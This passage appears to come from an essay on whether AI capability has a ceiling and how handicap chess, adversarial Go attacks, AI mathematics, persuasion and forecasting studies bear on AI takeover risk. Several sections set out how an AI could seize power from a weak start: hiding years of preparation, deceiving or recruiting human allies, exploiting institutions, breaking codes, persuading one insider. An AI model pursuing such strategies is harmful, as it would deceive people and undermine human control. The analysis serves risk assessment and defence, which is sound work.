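| Two knights | 6 | Classical | About 2000 |
| Queen, while the opponent gives up a knight | 6 | Blitz | Grandmaster, about 2580 |
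| Queen | 9 | Blitz | Nearly an international master |

The fourth row comes from a public challenge described in Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Lc0 offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win more than half the points in 30 consecutive games. In the first 300 games, at three minutes a side, Leela took over 86 per cent of the points. Lc0 then allowed an extra second per move. After several more days and more than 400 games, Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won by 20 to 14. No other grandmaster came close. Lc0 then set a challenge in which Leela starts without either knight. Kacper Drozdowski, an international master, had already beaten Leela convincingly at those odds in practice games.

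### Time, practice and larger handicaps

The blitz results make Leela look stronger than it would be against people with time to think. Playing without a rook, it performed about 600 rating points worse in classical games than in blitz. A 40-move classical game gives each player about 25 times as much time, and a 600-point difference changes the odds by a factor of about 30. So the humans' odds improved roughly in proportion to the extra time, though the blitz and classical games had different players. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a match against an earlier version of Leela that played without a knight, with two wins, one loss and five draws. Each side had an hour plus 30 seconds a move.

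On the forum TalkChess, the chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected that blitz proves nothing, because people make silly mistakes when rushed. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, agreed that Leela's rating would be several hundred points lower in long games, but said that top players rarely play those for small prizes. Whittington is right about chess skill, but being rushed may be realistic in a conflict with AI. If AI systems act much faster than governments can meet and decide, people would face similar time pressure, and anything that slowed events down would help them a lot.

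*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which charts Lichess games with many different handicaps, suggests three reasons why the online figures also overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning regularly move on to something harder, while those who keep losing find it interesting and stay. Players copy Leela's fast pace. They may also resign early, since the games don't affect their ratings and Leela always accepts another. The paper's guess is that such effects add a couple of hundred points to Leela's apparent strength.

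Leela loses when its handicap is large enough. One person who had played about 15 ordinary games in their life faced Leela without its bishops and knights. They drew one game and won another within about nine attempts, in 40 minutes. Once Leela has only two or three pieces left, an opponent can check every threat before moving, leaving Leela little to exploit.

Nobody knows how much further the limit could move. It has already moved a long way since the first version of Leela without a queen, which had an estimated Lichess rating of about 1800 in games of 10 minutes or more, according to Lc0. Leela learned from an imitation of the average strong human, whereas a program that studied one person's past games could aim at that person's particular mistakes. But no program can force a win from a position that is lost against correct play. It needs the opponent to make mistakes, and a larger handicap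 requires bigger ones.

### What chess leaves out

The value of extra material also depends on how skilled the player is. Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. Similarly, humanity's resources would count for much less if governments reacted slowly or disagreed about what was happening.

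Chess players see the whole board and know that the game has begun, whereas an AI could gain an advantage by preparing for years before anyone realised there was a contest. Secrecy can also hurt the AI, because it might not know who was watching its computers or which of its opportunities were traps. But the side that starts with less has more to gain from hiding, since preparing openly invites the stronger side to attack first.

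Chess players can't invent new pieces during a game. In the real world, new weapons and new ways to make money can change the balance of power without a fight, which again favours skill. This advantage is smaller if inventions need slow experiments that other people might notice.

Unlike chess pieces, people can change sides. An AI that started without an army could hire, deceive or persuade people who had one, much as outnumbered conquerors have relied on local allies. Humans can find allies too, including other AI systems. A grandmaster with an extra rook and secret help from Stockfish would beat Leela almost every time, which is why the Lc0 project refused to pay anyone it suspected of using a program. The most useful lesson of odds chess for defenders may be that a weaker AI that reliably does what people want could be enough to keep a material advantage against a cleverer one.

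The human players in these games also had plenty of practice. The amateur needed about 50 games to beat Stockfish when it played without a rook, and Xiong had a losing record on the first day. If an AI defeated humanity, we would not get a second attempt. An AI that people caught might not get another attempt either, but it could have rehearsed. Having only one attempt probably hurts humans more, because so far we have been the side that learns mainly from its defeats.

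Two differences between handicap chess and a real conflict favour humanity. The first AI to try to eliminate humanity might own no factories or weapons, a much larger handicap than a missing queen. And a chess player only has to trap one king, while an AI that meant to cause extinction would have to kill everyone. Leela's results are therefore better evidence that an AI could seize power from a weak starting position than that it could cause extinction.

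### Hidden weaknesses in Go programs

The board game Go also has a handicap system, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, puts the two stones at a lead of about 17 points. Shin also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

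Shin lost the first game badly. He won the second by 4.5 points after playing a long standard opening that filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. The Korean newspaper 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) reports that Shin won the third by 11.5 points by avoiding fights, the Go equivalent of exchanging pieces. KataGo, like Stockfish, was not trained specifically to exploit people, so a version with that training might well have won.

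Amateurs have also beaten KataGo without any handicap, by exploiting a weakness that nobody noticed for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, using about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The program gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until just before it loses the ring. The program won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best humans. It won 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions before every move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

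The attacking program is terrible at Go. FAR AI's *Human games* describes a novice on the research team beating it easily. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats every professional. Strength in Go therefore can't be a single quantity. Elo ratings treat it as one, so they would wrongly predict at least one of these matches.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Wang and colleagues report that one of them also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones, a handicap that would let a human professional beat anyone.

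KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against the repaired program. After further training, it won 47 per cent against a stronger setting. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that repair and two others:

- More training on ring positions. A new attacker beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91 per cent of games with a different trick, which tempts it into giving away two stones. Another beat the May 2024 version 56 per cent of the time with a larger ring, even when KataGo searched deeply.
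- Nine rounds of training in which an attacker and KataGo took turns to improve. A fresh attacker won 81 per cent of games, after training with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. It did worse when KataGo searched more.
- A different kind of neural network. It had the same weakness with rings.

An AI can therefore be far better than any human on average and still have a fault that a beginner could learn to avoid. This gives some hope to defenders, who might find similar faults in a dangerous AI. But people had played KataGo since 2019 without discovering this fault. Finding it took another program, a great deal of computing power and a copy of KataGo that stayed the same while the attacker practised. Humans could test an AI in this way before releasing it, but this would be much harder once the AI was acting against them, especially if it could learn from its first defeat.

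The same method also works against humans. Leela's developers trained it against an imitation of human players, and it learned which mistakes people make. An AI with enough records of how governments, companies and armies behave could look for their weaknesses in the same way, and these institutions take much longer to retrain than a Go program.

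## Results in mathematics and algorithms

A chess or Go program usually plays one person at a time, but an AI working on a famous open problem in mathematics competes with something much closer to a civilisation. The people who failed to solve the problem had books, computers and one another's help, and the AI can't have learned the answer from its training data because nobody knows it. The mathematician Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, counts 16 "polymath" projects between 2009 and 2021, in which anybody could help work on mathematical problems online. One of them tried and failed to settle the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in November 2026.

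The test favours AI in one respect. Suppose two equally good solvers with different strengths each solve a random half of the same thousand problems. The second will solve about 250 of the 500 that the first did not, and anyone who examined only those 500 would think the second solver superior. People had already solved the problems that suited them, so a few AI successes among the rest would prove little. The evidence is stronger if AI solves a problem that the best mathematicians had kept returning to for decades, or solves a great many problems at once, and both happened in the autumn of 2026.

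### The main results

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) proves that it can. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force pushes it, and a vortex forms that spins faster as it shrinks, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. Real water never reaches infinite speed, because it is made of molecules, whereas the equations treat it as continuous. A computer has checked every step of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

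OpenAI's staff chose the problem and set separate groups of AI agents to prove or disprove it. They moved agents from other problems when this one looked promising, and passed the best ideas between groups. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had meanwhile used AI on related equations. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw this work, but cannot rule out that data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

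On 6 October OpenAI released more than 370 further results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle with many variables, in which each rule links two of them so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It is easy to check whether all the rules can hold at once, by guessing one value and following the rules. The conjecture states that when some rules conflict, it is extremely hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold from puzzles in which hardly any can. It implies limits for many practical problems, such as splitting people into two groups so that as many pairs of enemies as possible end up apart. A known fast method always separates at least 87.8 per cent as many pairs as the best possible split. The proof means that no fast method can guarantee more, even one devised by a superintelligence, unless a whole class of apparently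 hard problems turns out to be easy.

Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper almost unreadable and its central construction completely new, "some alien craziness", according to messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Human researchers weren't hopelessly far behind, though. Three of them rushed to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026).

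Linear programming finds the best plan under simple limits, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make from its materials. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the best plan lies at a corner. The standard simplex method walks along the edges from corner to corner. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the shortest walk between any two corners takes at most n − d steps, where n is the number of faces and d the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its shortest walk exceeded this limit by only 5 per cent, according to the optimisation researcher Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Experts then disagreed about a weaker version, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n and d.

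On 24 November OpenAI disproved that version as well, so no rule for choosing the next corner can make the simplex method fast in every case. The same day, it published a different method that is always fast, meaning the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the computing it used or how much people steered the model.

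The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. If each whole number x had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes below a million, and there are actually 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in such an estimate up to n is never more than about √n times a slowly growing factor. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after several independent programs had accepted it.

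Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. He combined two ideas in a simpler setting and steered Anthropic's model Claude towards the matching case for prime numbers, and Claude then went well beyond what he could follow. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of months of repeated, expert-guided work. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage cannot say how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing, but assumes both matter.

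A person may have proved the Riemann hypothesis first. On the same day, *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) presented a long draft proof that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Nobody has confirmed the proof, and Persiflage doubts that it is correct. If it is, the Riemann result will be weaker evidence of a gap between AI and mathematicians as a whole.

### Speed, numbers or quality of thought

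OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of the work behind Navier–Stokes. About 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours, which makes

10,000 × 88 = 880,000 agent-hours

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. If an agent does as much in an hour as a person does, the agents did about 440 years of a person's work in less than four days.

That equation is doubtful. The total is an upper bound, because many agents joined partway through. Counting words gives a much higher figure. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 100 billion words, which would take someone thinking aloud at 9,000 words an hour more than 5,000 working years. But many agents must have repeated one another's attempts, and mathematicians do a lot of their thinking without words. The human equivalent could be far below 440 years or more than ten times that.

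Even 440 years of work may be no more than people had already spent on the problem. Five mathematicians working full time since 1934, when Jean Leray did the first major work on it, would have spent 460 years. So it isn't clear that the agents succeeded by doing more work than mathematicians had. Running many agents at once did make the result quick, since a single agent would have had to run continuously for a century to work the same number of hours.

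Most of the other results took far less work.

| Result | AI effort | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Ten results, August | About $2,000 of tokens in total | Prepared the papers with the model's help |
| Blowup in the Euler equations (fluids without viscosity), September | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours | Chose the problem |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | Chose the problem, moved agents and shared ideas between groups |
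| More than 370 results, October | On average, the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Usually wrote one prompt |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Not disclosed | An expert guided Claude for months |

The August figure comes from thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* and works out at $200 a result. One of those results settled a question that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student (*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, 2026). The October average comes from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of that batch needed one prompt to one agent. These averages understate the cost of a result if they leave out the computing used in failed attempts. Navier–Stokes cost much more, at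 millions of dollars, according to what OpenAI told Axios for *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The number of agents can't explain results that needed only one. AI companies could also have run thousands of copies of their 2024 models, but probably no number of copies would have solved Navier–Stokes. The quality of each agent's thinking seems to have mattered most, with the number of agents helping on the hardest problem and their speed reducing years of work to days.

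Part of that quality is breadth. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people could learn all of it, but an AI doesn't have to specialise the way people do in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' model.

### Two ceilings measured exactly

People can usually only guess how much room for improvement remains, but for a few algorithms AI has now measured it. The Fourier transform takes N measurements of a signal, such as a recorded sound, and works out how much of each frequency the signal contains. Calculating every frequency separately takes about N² steps. The fast Fourier transform, in use since the 1960s, takes about N log N steps, and for decades many people thought nobody could do better.

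OpenAI beat that bound by a tiny margin on 6 October. Aaronson gives the new count as N(log N)^0.9999999999999, though the number of 9s is approximate. On 24 November OpenAI found a much better method and proved it essentially optimal. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, gives the optimum as N(log N)^(1/2+o(1)), or roughly N√(log N), where o(1) is a correction that vanishes as N grows. The proof covers linear circuits, the standard model for this problem, in which each step multiplies two numbers by constants and adds the results.

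The table applies these formulas to a million points. It uses base-2 logarithms and ignores constants, so only the ratios mean much.

| Method | Approximate steps |
|---|---|
| Each frequency separately | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Fast Fourier transform | 20,000,000 |
| OpenAI's October method | 20,000,000, less a fraction of one step |
| Proved optimum | 4,500,000 |

The greatest possible gain over the fast Fourier transform is therefore

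(N log N) / (N√(log N)) = √(log N) = √19.9 ≈ 4.5

For a billion points it is still only about 5.5. The constants that the formulas omit could easily cancel the gain on a real computer.

People had misjudged this ceiling, but it was close to what the fast Fourier transform had already achieved. The transform had made the calculation 50,000 times shorter, and any further gain is limited to a factor of 20, because every method has to use all million measurements, which takes about a million steps. Even a superintelligence therefore cannot find a thousandfold improvement within this model, although a program that needs only an approximate answer, or only the few strongest frequencies, can sometimes do much less work.

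Experts made the opposite mistake about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes n³ steps for tables with n rows. By 2026 the best known method took about n^2.373 steps, and many researchers were confident that somebody would eventually reach n². OpenAI reached n^(9/4) in October, and in November proved that no method can take fewer. For n = 10,000, again ignoring constants, the gain over the previous record is about threefold, and the further tenfold gain from reaching n² is impossible. Neural networks spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication, so the proof rules out one way to make AI faster. Developers can still look for networks that need fewer or less exact multiplications.

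A mathematician studying an algorithm can have much room to improve even when the algorithm itself has little. There was little room to speed up the Fourier transform, but people had failed for about sixty years to find out how fast it could be computed. For the risk of extinction, the room to improve the algorithm is often what matters, because a brilliant discovery gives an AI no advantage in a conflict if it only makes a calculation four times faster.

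### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5 per cent. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had yet solved.

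Going from 5 to 97.6 per cent in 14 months is very fast progress, but it doesn't measure how high the ceiling is, because a system that can only just answer the hardest question gets the same score as one that could answer much harder questions. Epoch also needs questions with known answers so that it can mark them, so a perfect score only shows that an AI has caught up with the people who wrote the test. Open problems don't have this limit, but they are hard to turn into a scale because nobody knows how difficult a problem is until someone solves it.

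### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to how AI companies use famous problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and colleagues accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They believe that using the problems as a benchmark harms mathematics.

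The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked before people understood it. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check of all 175,187 files and found no errors. His guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen assumptions that it did not prove. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects people to need years to work out the ideas. Persiflage thinks that work on the hypothesis can now begin, and compares Alpöge to someone who has found the right book in an endless library.

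The medallists are right about what mathematics is for, but their distinction gives little reason to think AI is less dangerous. A hostile AI could use a result that no human understood, and that would make the AI harder to stop. Their argument does point to abilities that these successes didn't test. People had already stated each of the famous problems and decided that it mattered. An AI planning a takeover would have to work out for itself which problems to solve.

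### Why success may not carry over

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. An agent can try thousands of ideas, discard those that fail and confirm when one works. The effort succeeds even if only one agent in 10,000 finds a proof. After the agents solved Navier–Stokes, translating the proof into Lean and checking it took only 17 more hours. Automatic checking also makes it easy to run reinforcement learning on huge numbers of exercises. In November, Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that had needed to be retracted, while several without one had.

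Computers can check answers to these problems automatically, proofs don't need experiments, and no opponent changes the problem while the agents work on it. A plan to defeat humanity would have none of these advantages. The same models do much less well in everyday research, where nobody can check an answer automatically. The results are therefore strong evidence of headroom in exact reasoning, but much weaker evidence of headroom in strategy or engineering.

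Cryptography could turn mathematical skill into power in the world, because breaking a code can be a matter of exact reasoning, and an attacker can tell at once whether a decoded message makes sense. Aaronson expects some of the coming AI algorithms to break codes now in use. He is virtually certain that AI companies already have at least one major result of this kind, though he is less sure what it is. An AI that broke a common code before anyone else knew it was possible might be able to steal money, read private messages and impersonate people in authority. Defenders who learned of the weakness first could replace the code, but changing it in every bank, phone and power station would take years.

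## Measured performance in persuasion, forecasting and practical work

An AI that set out to defeat humanity would need to predict what people will do and persuade some of them to help it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025, quoted on their blog, AI Snake Oil), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

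Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI far outperforms people at chess, where human memory and calculation are obvious weaknesses, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. They argue that in many other tasks, most of the remaining error comes from randomness in the events themselves, some of it due to chaos. If skilled people already make almost as few forecasting errors as possible, AI has little room to outperform them. AI faces a different obstacle in persuasion, because people have good reason to resist being talked into something that harms them.

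If they are right, turning ability into power becomes much harder. An AI might solve the Navier–Stokes problem and still be no better than a good diplomat at predicting how a government will react, or than a good recruiter at winning allies. It would have to rely on speed, numbers or technology instead.

### Persuading strangers

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a study led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants. Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in training computation added only about 1.6 percentage points of attitude change. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and telling it which strategy to use increased it by up to 27 per cent. The best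 strategy was to give people a lot of facts and evidence. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

A gain of 1.6 points for every factor of ten suggests a fairly low ceiling. If this trend continued for the nine orders of magnitude by which software might still improve, it would add about 14 points, which would only double the effect of the models that Hackenburg's team tested next. But the trend may not hold that far, and better training methods could matter more than size.

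*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four more experiments, with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

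The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was the top performers among 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The 19 professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

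| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Even the best human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

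Eight hours of coaching improved the debaters' performance so little that the gain could have been due to chance. The coaching tool let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions and read what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters did fall to zero when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. So the AI won by saying more, not by arguing better, word for word, than a champion debater.

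Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12, and groups that made more claims generally changed more minds. This can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation and did as well as the slowed AI. Additional claims also have diminishing returns. Tripling the AI's claims from 12 to 37 added about four points, and if the same pattern held, adding another four points would take more than 100 claims in a quarter of an hour, which is more than most people could read.

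Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation with whether people felt their partner had lied (0.05, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People's ability to notice falsehoods therefore offers little defence against persuasion, at least by a stranger in a short conversation.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers whose firm had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21 pence.

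This barely counts as persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Most people are glad to give a few pence to help children, which is very different from an officer giving up control of a weapon and risking prison. The experiments do refute a weaker claim, that trained people would at least match AI at changing minds. But Narayanan and Kapoor could point to their condition about simple automated tools. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use text written by AI, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed people down. Since speed was most of the AI's advantage, a debater with a file of prepared answers might have done noticeably better.

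### Months of influence

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

A takeover would probably not depend on one conversation with a stranger. An AI that someone talked to every day could remember which arguments had worked, wait until that person was angry or lonely, and become a trusted friend. Suppose each conversation has a lasting effect of 1.9 points. Ten conversations would move someone 19 points if the effects added up, but only about two if each conversation just renewed the effect of the last. Hackenburg and colleagues leave whether the effects add up as a question for future research,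 and it can't be settled with their data.

An AI that befriended someone over months could also lose influence, because the person would have time to discover its false claims and could check them with other people or another AI. The experiments only included people who had volunteered to chat and had no connection with the persuader. It might be harder for an AI to influence someone whose family or colleagues were arguing the other side, because people often trust those they know more than a well-informed stranger.

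The average effect may also be a poor measure of the danger from a hostile AI. Winning an election would require shifting many people slightly, but getting into a guarded laboratory might require persuading only one of several thousand employees, and the AI could approach them all. Even if the ceiling for persuading any one person is low, an AI no more persuasive than a skilled human could still succeed, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

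### How to score a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability they gave each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose a forecaster gives the favourite a 70 per cent chance in each of ten elections, and seven of the favourites win. The score is

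(7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21

If every favourite really had a 70 per cent chance of winning, the forecaster's score of about 0.21 is the best anyone could expect, including a superintelligence with the same information. It is only slightly better than the 0.25 that somebody would score by saying 50 per cent every time.

This is the floor that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, and it depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose private polls revealed that five of the favourites had a 90 per cent chance and the other five only 50 per cent. The expected score for someone who saw these polls would be

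(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.17

The lower limit on forecasting error holds only for a given set of facts. An AI that can read more than other forecasters, or that steals polling data, can therefore get below the limit that applies to them.

ForecastBench, the main test that compares AI forecasters with people, converts Brier scores to percentages. According to Epoch AI, 100 per cent is perfect, 50 per cent is an uninformed guess and 0 per cent is as wrong as possible. The formula 1 − √(Brier score) fits all three points. By that formula, the ideal forecaster of the ten elections would score only 54 per cent, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean there is much room for improvement.

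### AI against superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with them. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the measured one about 41 per cent of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also scored too close to the superforecasters to tell which were more accurate.

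Some ForecastBench questions come from databases of figures such as share prices and economic statistics, and these suit a machine that can look up many numbers. Others come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and more often need judgement about something that has never happened before. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. That median pools many people's opinions, so it is a reasonable proxy for the teams in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

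A serious weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticizes this in *Not So Fast*. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but the criticism is fair, and the institute itself warns that its estimate gets less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

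Humans have done better in live contests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports four quarterly contests between a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. The professionals led every time, by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025. These contests are more than a year old, which is a long time in AI, but the professionals still led the individual bots on the same project's current leaderboard.

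### Whether forecasts are close to the floor

If AI and the best humans have reached the same accuracy, both may have reached the limit set by chance, or they may just happen to be level while both can still improve. Market prices offer a way to investigate, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price of each market question, and a forecaster can do quite well by copying it.

Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether anyone did better than that. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been given. After allowing for the few among so many who would look good by luck, Dominus found that none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

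That looks like a floor, but it could equally reflect a shared lack of new information. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) compared forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench with market prices. Forecasts by leading AI models added almost no information to the market price, and this did not improve over two years as models grew larger. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round for which their forecasts are public.

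The two findings are compatible. A friend who follows a local election may be less accurate than the betting market but still know something the market doesn't, so combining their forecasts can give a better one than either alone. If superforecasters could improve on the market price, its error was not already as low as possible, and AI had room to improve too. One round of human forecasts is weak evidence for this, and Vaticinus is not a well-known research group.

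Some people may already be doing better. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI superforecasters are here*, Scott Alexander describes meeting someone who claimed to use AI to beat the stock market by 25 per cent and prediction markets by similar margins. Alexander believes such claims but accepts that this one could be luck. People who lose money with an AI forecaster are also less likely to mention it. If the profits are real and last for several years, they will be much better evidence against a low ceiling than any leaderboard, because market prices already reflect the knowledge and computer analysis of many people.

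### How the prediction is holding up

The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* as falsified or soon to be. That seems premature for forecasting. AI has probably drawn level with the best human forecasters, but the paper predicted only that AI wouldn't get meaningfully ahead of them, and nobody has yet shown that it has. The paper will have been right about the ceiling if AI scores stop rising near the human level over the next couple of years, and wrong if they keep rising.

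The persuasion half of the prediction has weaker support. AI clearly outperforms trained people in short text conversations, so debating champions typing at normal speed had not reached the limit on persuasion. The wording about self-interest keeps the prediction from being refuted for now, mainly because nobody has tested it with anything larger than a £1 bonus, and tests with higher stakes would raise ethical problems.

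Even if the prediction about forecasting is right, it gives limited protection. One AI system could make thousands of forecasts overnight at the level of the best human teams, on questions that no team has time to look at. It could also act on its forecasts. An AI that can't tell who will win an election might still work out which of its plans would work whoever won.

### Ordinary office work

People still do better than present AI systems at many practical tasks, but this gap is not evidence of a ceiling on AI capability. If a person can do a job well, the best possible AI must be able to do it at least as well, unless the job requires being human.

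In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating data centres and planning research (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would have. It had one attempt, without human help. Staff marked the results against the standard they expect of one another.

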